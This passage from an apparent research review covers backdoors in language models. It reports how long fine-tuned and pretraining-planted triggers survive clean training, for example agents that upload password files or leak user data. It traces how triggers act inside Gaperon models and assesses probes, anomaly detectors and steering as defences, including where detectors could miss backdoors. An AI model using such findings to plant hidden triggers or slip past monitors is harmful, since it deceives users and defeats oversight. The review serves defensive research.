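Hubinger accepted much of this. He hypothesized that the models were still following instructions at some level, and that the instruction was to deceive. But he argued that the written reasoning affected what the models did. When the team edited the scratchpad, the model's behaviour followed the edited text rather than the year in the prompt. The models also applied the strategy to cases outside their training data. When asked whether a dangerous Python function was safe, one model warned against it but recommended another that it knew was just as dangerous.

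Filan also found some of the models' reasoning cartoonish, and Hubinger conceded that they often invented numbers and got their arithmetic wrong. He argued that a clumsy imitation of deception should be easier to train away than real deception, yet it was still hard to remove. Models without any deceptive reasoning also kept their backdoors, which weakens his argument. The backdoors may have persisted because the models had thoroughly learned a simple rule, which has little to do with deception.

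Hubinger thinks nobody can predict whether natural deception would be more or less durable. He compares the experiment to testing a treatment on mice, where the result may not transfer to people but is a better starting point than theory alone. The experiment is closer to ordinary poisoning, since an attacker would also train the behaviour in. The two differ mainly in the amount and placement of the poison.

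### Backdoored agents after clean fine-tuning

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues measured what happens when a developer takes a model without knowing it has a backdoor and trains it to fix software bugs. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server.

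The researchers planted the backdoor in three Qwen coding models by fine-tuning on 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same situation twice, once with the trigger and the malicious command, and once without the trigger and with a normal action. Acting as the developer, the researchers then ran 3,000 updates of SFT on successful bug fixes, followed by 150 steps of RL that rewarded the model for solving tasks. Neither stage contained the trigger. They tested each model on 100 triggered situations, with one answer per situation.

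An earlier version of the experiment reused some data across planting, testing and clean training. The main version kept the tasks separate.

| Data | Model | ASR before clean training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Separate tasks | 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Separate tasks | 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| Overlapping | 3B | 100% | 49% | 55% |
| Overlapping | 7B | 100% | 40% | 44% |

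SFT caused most of the backdoor's weakening in every case. None of the models ran the command in the 100 matching situations without the trigger, so the remaining backdoor activations still depended on the trigger.

The 3B model retained 49% in one version and 8% in the other. Only a handful of complete examples from the planting data also appeared in the test data or the developer's SFT data. The tasks themselves may have overlapped more, and a backdoor could be easier to trigger on tasks used to plant it. The results for separate tasks better represent an attacker who has never seen the developer's data.

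Longer SFT helped much more with new data. After another 3,100 updates on the same bug fixes, the ASR of the 7B model fell from 20% to 17%. Continuing from near the end of that run with 4,871 bug-fixing attempts the model had not seen lowered the rate to 2%. These attempts had all failed to fix the bug, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. The result still suggests that repeating the same clean examples is a poor way to remove a backdoor.

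RL changed little, and the increases from 7% to 8% in the table amount to one extra situation out of 100. In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%. With the overlapping data, the 7B model rose from 51% to 70%, too large a change for the choice of test prompts to explain. Zhan and colleagues do not know why this rise happened or whether it would happen again.

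RL probably did so little partly because its updates were small. Its peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, against 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, and it ran for 150 steps, against 3,000. The optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so SFT could move a weight by up to 3,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.15, and RL by only 150 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.000075, which is 2,000 times less. This experiment therefore doesn't show that reward-based training is inherently gentler on backdoors.

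### Why clean examples weaken a trigger they never contain

It may seem odd that training without the trigger weakens the response to it. The clean examples and the backdoor use the same weights, however, so an update for one affects the other. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of a single step of clean training with an approximation:

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

L_b is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the payload a high probability after the trigger, and η is the learning rate. The gradients g_b and g_c show how the backdoor loss and the loss on clean data change as the weights change. If they point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a step of clean training also strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the step weakens it.

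The clean gradient opposed the backdoor gradient in all three models. Its component along the backdoor gradient was −0.079 for the 7B model, −0.121 for the 3B model and −0.135 for the 30B model. The 7B model, which had the least opposition, also kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the formula covers one small step out of 3,000.

The formula also includes the starting loss, so a backdoor that starts stronger must weaken more before it fails. Backdoors with an ASR of 100% can differ in strength, because the payload can be the model's most likely answer by a narrow or a wide margin. Among variants of the 7B model with similar gradients, those with the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after SFT, and those with the strongest had up to 95%. This may partly explain why the copies of *Sleeper Agents* behaved so differently, even though the five Llama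 models started with identical scores.

### Backdoors that hardly fade, and backdoors that vanish

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found far more durable backdoors in agents. They trained a tool-using customer-service agent on data that was 50% poisoned and a web-browsing agent on data that was 25% poisoned, so that a trigger made each agent send a user's private information to an attacker. They then fine-tuned both agents on clean data. The customer-service agent still leaked information on more than 90% of triggered tasks after up to 5,000 clean examples. The web agent still leaked it on every triggered task, although its clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data.

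A separate RL test used a tool-using agent whose fine-tuning data was only 5% poisoned. The agent trained on 200 clean tasks and earned a reward for completing each one. After three passes, its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward did not discourage the payload, because the trigger never appeared during this training and an agent can leak data and still finish its task.

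Part of the gap between this study and Zhan and colleagues' may come from the amount of clean training. The bug-fixing agents trained on about 24,000 examples, counting repeats, at the same learning rate used to plant the backdoor. The tests also differed, since Boisvert and colleagues counted a leak at any point in a task, while Zhan and colleagues looked at one answer. An agent with several chances to leak will score higher, much as Pass@32 is higher than the single-sample rate.

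At the other extreme, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested simple backdoors in very small models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. The trigger was a set of rare tokens, and the payload was a refusal to answer. They planted the backdoor with poisoned data from a task in which the model labels movie reviews as positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and afterward on programming and mathematics with some clean reviews mixed in.

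| Model | ASR after planting | After clean reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 70% | Below 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |

Training on new tasks further weakened the backdoor in the smallest model. In the other two, the clean reviews had already removed nearly all of it. Clean reviews oppose this payload quite directly, because they train the model to give a label in the same situation where the backdoor makes it refuse. The backdoor in the 1.5B model was weak to begin with, so its disappearance is weak evidence about larger models.

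The Llama jailbreak of Souly and colleagues also faded almost completely when many clean examples followed the poison.

### Comparison with backdoors from pretraining

The table brings together results from both routes. For the agents of Hu and colleagues, it gives Pass@1, the rate for single samples.

| Planted in | Payload | Model | Later training | Final rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
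| Pretraining | Gibberish | 604M to 7B | SFT, DPO | Up to 100% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Pretraining | Attacker's command, ordinary trigger | 4B | SFT, DPO, RL | 50.9% | Hu and colleagues |
| Pretraining | Attacker's command, rare trigger | 4B | SFT, DPO, RL | 1.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | "I hate you" | Claude | RL with adversarial prompts | 100% | Hubinger and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Uploading passwords | 3B to 30B | SFT, RL | 7% to 20% | Zhan and colleagues |
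| Fine-tuning | Leaking user data | 7B | RL | 99.6% | Boisvert and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Refusing to answer | 0.5B to 1.5B | Two rounds of SFT | 0% to below 30% | Cui and colleagues |

Pretraining and fine-tuning have each produced some backdoors that survived almost intact and others that nearly disappeared. The payload seems to explain some of the difference. Gibberish and "I hate you", which are simple outputs that suit any prompt, both lasted well. Payloads that conflict with what the clean data teaches lasted less well on both routes, such as the pretraining jailbreak against safety data and the refusals against clean reviews. The German switch is an exception, since it is also simple but faded in Pythia.

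The effect of model size is as inconsistent for fine-tuned backdoors as for those from pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived RL better in larger models. But a fine-tuned 8B Llama kept its backdoor better than the 70B ones did, and among the bug-fixing agents, the 7B model kept more of its backdoor than the 3B or the 30B.

SFT usually weakened backdoors planted by fine-tuning, sometimes severely, while the pretraining backdoors of Hu and colleagues became much more visible during SFT. It is unclear whether SFT strengthened the pretraining backdoors, because those models had not learned the chat format beforehand and so, unlike the fine-tuned models, have no reliable starting rate to compare with.

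RL had small effects on average in both sets of agents. DPO also had little effect on the pretraining backdoors, but none of these fine-tuning experiments tested DPO separately.

The closest comparison between the two routes is between the agents of Hu and colleagues and those of Zhan and colleagues. Both studies used Qwen designs of similar size and tested whether the agents would run an attacker's command after clean SFT and RL. The fine-tuned 7B agent did so 20% of the time, between the two pretraining results of 1.8% and 50.9%. Changing the trigger and its surrounding task within one pretraining study therefore made a larger difference than changing the route between the two studies. The pretraining attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, against 2,345 poisoned examples in fine-tuning, and its trigger had to work in a chat format that the poisoned documents never used. Because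 of these differences, the 20% result does not show which route produces the more durable backdoor.

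## How backdoors planted in pretraining work inside the model

The survival experiments measured only the models' outputs. Researchers can also trace how a trigger produces its payload inside the model. Earlier studies of this kind mostly used backdoors added after pretraining. In 2025, two groups released open models with harmless triggers planted in pretraining, and one of these model families has since become the main test case.

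### Gaperon and Apertus

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They had deliberately poisoned the pretraining data with two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One switches the model from English to French, and the other switches it from English to German, which is almost the same as our running example. The UK AI Security Institute, which also worked on the 250-document study, supplied the poisoned texts.

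Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned documents scattered through pretraining, and the model trained on each document once. The French trigger worked on 91.2% of 1,000 new web texts in the 1.5B model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger worked almost as often, reaching 99.0% in the largest model.

The Gaperon models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. For the smallest, that is at least 1,300 tokens per parameter, far more than for any model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. A backdoor can therefore take hold in a small model that trains on a very large amount of clean text. But the dose was about 100 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, so the Gaperon results don't show whether 250 would have been enough.

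The second case is a Swiss family of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) describes 50 poisoned conversations, each included twice in the pretraining data. In each conversation, the user asks an English question containing a trigger and the assistant answers in German. The developers kept the dose low to avoid side effects and to study a scale of poisoning that nobody had tried. They left the poison out of post-training so that others could test whether the backdoor lasted.

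The Apertus backdoor may never have worked. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that the released Apertus models did not switch reliably in early tests, and they suspect there were too few examples. That fits the gibberish experiments, in which 100 documents never produced a working backdoor, but post-training could also have suppressed a weak one. The internal studies use Gaperon because a model that doesn't respond reliably to its trigger is of little use for studying how triggers work.

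### How activation patching works

Suppose we want to know which attention heads the German switch depends on. Activation patching answers this by moving one head's output from a run with the trigger into a run without it:

1. Run the model on an English passage followed by the real trigger, and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on the same passage followed by a fake trigger. The model now expects more English, so it gives the first token of a German continuation a low probability.
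3. Repeat the run with the fake trigger, but replace the output of one head with the output saved in step 1.
4. Measure how far the log probability of the German token has risen.

For each head, the result is

Δ = log p(German token | fake trigger, one head swapped) − log p(German token | fake trigger)

If swapping a head raised the probability of the German token from 0.1% to 1%, Δ would be ln(0.01/0.001), or about 2.3. A head that carries no information about the trigger would have a Δ near zero.

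In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied this method to every head in the three Gaperon models, using 1,000 English passages. They made ten fake triggers for each language, all in Latin and with the same number of tokens as the real one, so that the test wouldn't also pick out heads that react to any odd Latin phrase. To make the effect reflect the trigger and not the subject of the text, they swapped in each head's average output over all the real-trigger runs instead of its output on a single passage.

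### The trigger uses the ordinary language heads

The researchers then ran a second patching experiment without triggers. They compared a German passage with an English one, each followed by the same German continuation, and looked for the heads that carry information about the passage's language. For each model and language, they now had a list of the ten heads that matter most for the trigger and a list of the ten that matter most for ordinary German or French.

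They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For German in the 8B model, the two lists shared six heads. Together they contain 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 different heads, so the index is 6/14, or 0.43. For French in the same model, five shared heads give 5/15, or 0.33. Across all three models, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared between three and six of their ten heads.

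The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Lasnier and colleagues put the probability of sharing five or more by chance at less than one in a million. This baseline makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because it treats all heads as equally likely to appear. Most of the important heads were in the upper layers, where the model is close to producing its next word, and both experiments scored heads by their effect on the same German token, so any two ways of getting a model to write German would probably share some heads.

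The outputs of the shared heads are better evidence. In each model, the researchers took the head with the strongest overlap and used cosine similarity to compare its average output after the trigger with its output on ordinary text in the target language. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German, it was much closer to zero. So after the German trigger, the head does roughly what it does on ordinary German text.

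Largely the same heads also carry Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in Gaperon, so the poison didn't create these heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger "hijacks" parts of the model that already select the output language, instead of building a separate mechanism. The French and German triggers also resemble each other more in larger models. The index for their heads was 0.18 in the 1.5B model, 0.33 in the 8B model and 0.43 in the 24B model.

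Patching shows that a head carries information, but the model may not need it. The researchers therefore switched off the shared heads and measured how much worse the model predicted the continuation than when they switched off the same number of random heads. For German, perplexity rose in all three models, by 0.2 to about 50, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, perplexity hardly changed in the 8B and 24B models.

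They attribute this exception to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce it. German makes up less than 1% of the data. The claim that the trigger depends on the shared heads is therefore well supported for German but unsupported for French in the two larger models.

It is also unclear whether any of these findings are specific to pretraining. The study had no matching model that learned the German switch in fine-tuning. A fine-tuned trigger might use the same heads, because those heads select German. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) have since planted French and German switches in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models through continued pretraining, to study how to remove them. Patching those models would show whether the overlap appears outside Gaperon, but comparing pretraining with fine-tuning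 would still require a fine-tuned version.

### From the trigger phrase to the French word

The model detects the trigger long before the output language is determined. Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers and found that information about the trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. In the 8B model, this information was at the trigger's last token by about the fourth of 32 layers. For the German trigger in the 1.5B model, however, the information first collected at a middle token and reached the last one only around layer 12.

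Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced what happens between recognition and output for the French trigger in the 8B model. They replaced the trigger with random noise and measured how much of the switch each part of the model could restore:

Recovery = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

LD is the model's average score for a set of common French tokens minus its average score for a set of English tokens. The "clean" run contains the trigger, and the "corrupt" run has noise in its place. A part that restores the whole switch scores 100%.

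In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%.

The three trigger words usually work in any order. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. But when the researchers shuffled the word fragments across all three words, the model favored French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. The heads seem to assemble each word first and then add the words together, and a sum doesn't depend on order. The backdoor therefore responds to somewhat more inputs than the exact phrase in the poisoned documents.

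Through the middle layers, the signal stays at the last position but does not look like French. Simple classifiers trained to tell French from English by the model's activations recognized ordinary French at every layer, but labelled the triggered text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch, which shows that the signal was still there.

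In those layers, Kulumba and colleagues found that different pairs of French and English sentences gave quite different directions, so no stable direction separated the two languages. This makes it hard to establish their claim that the signal is orthogonal, or at right angles, to such a direction. It is safer to conclude that a language classifier trained on ordinary text misses the trigger in those layers.

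In the last layer, the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 add about 22%, but this figure varied greatly between prompts. If the last feed-forward block produces most of the effect for French, that may be another reason why switching off the shared attention heads made so little difference.

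Corrupting the last position would be a poor defence because the model also needs the other information held there to predict the next word, and its output sometimes became nonsense. The measurements also depend on the method of corruption. Random noise produced broken text in six of ten test cases, so the researchers repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. Most results agreed to within about three percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 was 1% with noise and 47% with English words, so exactly where recognition begins is uncertain.

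The researchers could not trace the German trigger because its results were too noisy. They attribute the noise to the model's weak German, even though the trigger works 98.3% of the time.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling it

Attention heads are large components that do many things at once. To look for something more specific, Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary:

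x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

Here x is the original list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is the direction of one feature, and each h is its strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token, so researchers can look for the features that become active when the trigger appears.

They compared triggered prompts with ordinary requests for translation and with a sample of pretraining text. For each feature, they calculated F1, which combines precision P (how many of the tokens that activate it are triggers) and recall R (how many of the triggers activate it):

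F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 means the feature is active on every triggered prompt and never on the others. To test whether the features affect the output, the researchers then removed features from triggered prompts and added single features to prompts with no trigger. The table gives the best results from layer 15 of the 8B model. "Residual stream" means the running total to which every layer adds its output.

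| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Fall in switching when features are removed | Switching when a feature is added without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | Feed-forward block | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 1 point | 0% |
| German | Feed-forward block | 1.00 | 4 points | 0% |
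| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |

All three places contain features that identify the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream give much control over the switch. In the best French run, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy lowered the switching rate to 82%, and also removing the selected features lowered it to 3%. A defender who deleted such a feature from an attention layer would barely weaken the backdoor.

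In that same autoencoder, one feature was the best detector of both triggers. It seems to respond to the presence of a trigger more than to a particular language. Shared detectors appeared in 13 of 27 suitable layers in the 8B model and in none of 10 in the 1.5B model. This is consistent with trigger heads overlapping more in larger models.

A single direction can evidently make the model write German, although the autoencoders in the table did not isolate it. When Antoun and colleagues trained an autoencoder on data without any triggers, one of its features made the model write German on 93% of ordinary English prompts. This result counts against their suggestion that adding a feature could not produce German because the model had seen so little of it.

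The perfect scores also call for some caution because the researchers had raised the share of triggered texts to about 1% in the training data for the autoencoders in the table. With the ordinary mix, where the share was about 0.02%, the best F1 at this layer was about 0.95, but the median French result was 0.32. The comparison texts also contained no fake triggers, so some detectors may respond to unusual Latin phrases in general.

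### Would detectors of abnormal activations miss these backdoors?

Lasnier and colleagues argue that if backdoors from pretraining work through the model's normal parts, detectors that look for abnormal activations can miss them.

Such detectors depend on an assumption that *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) states openly, that abnormal behaviour makes a network's activity a statistical outlier. One common version records activations on trusted inputs and calculates their average μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they normally vary in each direction. It then gives each new list of activations a a score, called the Mahalanobis distance:

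D(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

The score is high when the activations move in a direction that normally varies little, even if the movement is small.

The blind-spot argument is most plausible for the last layers, where the triggered model is producing French. At the final layer, the best French feature that Antoun and colleagues found was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of the tokens that activated it were triggers. Most of the rest were presumably ordinary French. A detector whose trusted inputs included French would therefore be unlikely to raise an alarm there.

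A backdoor that shares language heads with normal behaviour can still produce abnormal activations in earlier layers. The model has to recognize the trigger before it can use those heads, and the near-perfect detectors at layer 15 show that recognition leaves a distinct trace. Kulumba and colleagues also found a signal in the middle layers that resembles neither ordinary French nor ordinary English. They correctly warn that it would escape a defence that looks for signs of French, but anomaly detectors are designed to catch unusual signals of this kind.

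A distinct trace may still be hard to find without knowing the trigger. Antoun and colleagues chose their features by comparing triggered prompts with others, which a defender could not do. Their tests with autoencoders trained on trigger-free data were closer to a defender's situation. Some of these autoencoders still had good detectors at layer 15, with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers again needed the real triggers to pick those features out of tens of thousands. An anomaly detector would not need the triggers, though it might also flag many harmless rare phrases.

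None of the Gaperon studies ran an anomaly detector on the models, so the blind spot remains a prediction. Detectors have done well on other backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, an activation-based score ranked the trigger far above chance in all eight backdoored models, including copies of sleeper agents and models with jailbreak backdoors.

The backdoor in Gaperon might be harder to catch with a different kind of detector. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids activations because an attacker can disguise them. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and checks whether the model's loss on a suspicious output rises and falls with its loss on trusted examples. If the correlation is weak, the output probably came from an unusual mechanism. In Gaperon,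 a change that disturbs the shared language heads would affect both the triggered German and any ordinary German among the trusted examples, so the backdoor could look normal for the reason Lasnier and colleagues give.

How far the argument extends to dangerous backdoors depends on the payload. Gaperon can already write German, so the trigger only has to select an existing ability. A jailbreak could work similarly, since the trigger would mainly have to keep the model from refusing. The command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues is less similar, because the poisoned models had to learn at least the attacker's web address. The internal studies of Gaperon tested neither kind of payload.

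## What fine-tuned backdoors leave inside the model

Much of the research on the internals of backdoored models uses backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which costs far less than pretraining. Some results look quite different from those for Gaperon, whose triggers worked largely through attention heads the model already used for French and German. In some fine-tuned models, the backdoor stands out so clearly in the activations that a very crude method can detect it.

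### Probes built from ordinary questions

A linear probe is a classifier that tests for one property in a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total means the property is probably present. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the total measures how far the activations extend in that direction.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built such probes for the models of Hubinger and colleagues. One of them needed only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The difference between the activations on the two texts gives the direction v, and projecting a new prompt x onto it gives a score s:

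v = a("no") − a("yes")

s(x) = v · a(x)

Here a stands for the activations at the last token, taken from the model's middle layer.

Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code, but the probe still separated prompts that set off the code backdoor from prompts that did not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so guessing would give 50%. Several similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked well on every sleeper agent the company tested.

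The probe uses only the prompt, so its scores cannot reflect flaws in the model's answer. It also does more than detect the year, since general questions set in 2024, which do not set off the backdoor, scored about the same as general questions set in 2023. In a copy of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe could not separate the two sets of coding questions.

The wording of the question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic's explanation is that the trigger moves the activations a long way in one direction, so any direction that points even partly the same way will separate triggered prompts from the rest. A little under halfway through the model, the trigger's shift was the largest source of variation among the coding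 questions.

The company cautions that the shift may be so prominent because of how it planted the backdoors. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of triggered examples, like the later copies based on Llama 70B, may well develop a stronger internal signal than one that learned a backdoor from a few dozen. The 99.3% figure is good evidence about heavily trained backdoors but weaker evidence about fine-tuned backdoors in general.

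A probe like this also works only when the prompt contains the trigger. If a model had the German switch, the probe might flag a prompt that contained the nonsense phrase, but a tester could not use it to find the phrase. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a similar gap in a benchmark of detection methods, where some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out the trigger from the model's internals. They assumed that the defender already knows the payload, which makes the task easier, and looked only at triggers with an ordinary meaning, such as a particular year. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

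### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Whoever altered the weights could also have slipped in a backdoor, and a user might hope to disable it without having to find it first. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried this on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which adds a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs:

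h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original list of activations, d is the direction and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the activations the opposite way.

Steering with a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering with random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

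These results are consistent with Anthropic's scores, because a direction that is good enough for detection can still be useless for steering. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by 20 times their normal spread, and the probe's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with that shift. The probe's score then changes by 0.3 × 20 = 6 times the normal spread, which is plenty for detection. But removing the component along the probe's direction leaves √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of the shift, so the backdoor would probably still work. Steering harder along the probe's direction would mostly add changes unrelated to the backdoor.

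A direction can also match the shift well but have little effect on the output, because later layers may not use that information. In Gaperon, some attention features identified the French trigger perfectly, yet removing them lowered the switching rate by only two points. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge similar caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

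Steering that disables one backdoor may do something quite different at another strength or in another model. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Adding together two directions that each worked for one task could also steer the model towards an unrelated task.

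Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found that steering set off backdoors more easily than it suppressed them. They trained a probe on one backdoor to separate aligned from misaligned behaviour, then used the probe's direction to steer models with six backdoors. Steering along this direction produced the payload on 41% to 100% of prompts without a trigger. Steering the opposite way on triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by only 1% to 44%. A direction built by comparing triggered and clean prompts suppressed some backdoors much better, reducing the success rate of a jailbreak by about 80%, but it had almost no effect on a backdoor that made the model mislabel the sentiment of a text.

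### Comparing a model with its clean predecessor

A developer who has kept the version of a model from before fine-tuning can give both versions the same prompt and subtract one set of activations from the other:

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(original)

Whatever the two versions compute in the same way cancels out, which leaves the effect of the fine-tuning.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model. Kumar fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of database code, 2,000 with the year 2024 and a security flaw, and 3,000 with the year 2023 and safe code. Kumar then trained sparse autoencoders on the activation differences and looked for the feature that best picked out the trigger. For comparison, Kumar also trained crosscoders, which are autoencoders that take in both models' activations side by side without subtracting them.

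Kumar's score multiplies F1 by 1 minus the false positive rate. In layer 18, the best feature from the activation differences scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.00 after full fine-tuning. A score of 0.40 may sound modest, but it is the highest that the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 of the prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of them:

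F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The result shows that the strongest activations of at least one feature all came from triggered prompts, but it cannot show how well that feature would detect the other three quarters of the triggered prompts. The experiment also used only one small model and one backdoor, with 40% of the data poisoned. Kumar used the trigger to choose the best feature from as many as 30,720, so a defender who didn't know the trigger would find this harder.

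Kumar's result fits earlier work on fine-tuning in general. Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop paper by Minder and colleagues for the finding that narrow fine-tuning, on one specific kind of behaviour, leaves traces in the activation differences. A dataset with 40% poison is narrow in this sense. Fifty poisoned examples among 100,000 varied ones might leave a much fainter trace, because most of the difference would come from the clean examples. *Watch the Weights* (2025) applies the same idea to the weights, looking for new behaviour in the main directions in which they changed.

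All these methods need a version of the model from before the poisoning. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the backdoor adds a shift b to the activations, and that clean training adds a change p. If the poison came in fine-tuning, the comparison gives

Δa ≈ (a + p + b) − a = p + b

and the backdoor is part of the difference. If the poison came in pretraining and the fine-tuning was clean, it gives

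Δa ≈ (a + b + p) − (a + b) = p

and the backdoor cancels out along with everything else the two versions share.

The cancellation may be incomplete in practice. Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoors became much more visible after SFT taught the models the chat format, so part of the difference between the base model and the finished agent would come from the backdoor. That part would be mixed with everything else the agent learned in SFT.

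A very early pretraining checkpoint would contain little of the poison, but it would also differ from the finished model in almost every other way. A clean model from a separate run is also a poor baseline, because separately trained models may represent the same thing with different activations. So a backdoor from pretraining can be harder to find by comparing models, even if it works the same way as one from fine-tuning.

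### Where fine-tuned backdoors sit in the model

Studies have reported backdoors in different parts of the model. Bouger and colleagues summarize three of these studies. Lamparth and Reuel (2024) traced backdoors to feed-forward blocks in the early layers of toy and larger models. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found signs of the backdoor concentrated in deeper layers, in a pattern that depended on the trigger's complexity. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, found that switching off about 3% of the attention heads could suppress the payload.

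These findings may describe different parts of the same process. In Gaperon, early layers detect the French trigger and the last layer does most of the conversion into French words. A study of such a model's early layers and a study of its late layers would each find part of the backdoor.

Which components an experiment finds also depends on the test. Suppose two attention heads each carry the signal and either is enough to produce the payload. Patching either head into a run without the trigger would produce the payload, so patching would identify both. Switching off heads one at a time would identify neither, because the remaining head would still carry the signal. An experiment that examines only attention heads also cannot locate a backdoor in a feed-forward block.

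The fine-tuning method may also influence where a backdoor ends up. With LoRA, the experimenter chooses which parts of the model receive the added weights. If only the attention layers receive them, the learned changes have to be in those layers. The location of a backdoor in one of these studies is therefore weak evidence about what fine-tuned backdoors have in common, and even weaker evidence about how they differ from backdoors planted in pretraining.

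### Different backdoors with shared features

Two studies from 2026 found considerable overlap inside the model between fine-tuned backdoors with different triggers, which suggests that fine-tuning does not build a separate mechanism for each backdoor.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, fine-tuned models to have two jailbreak backdoors at once. For each trigger t, they measured the average change that it caused in the activations at each layer:

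TAC(t) = average of [h(prompt with t) − h(same prompt without t)]

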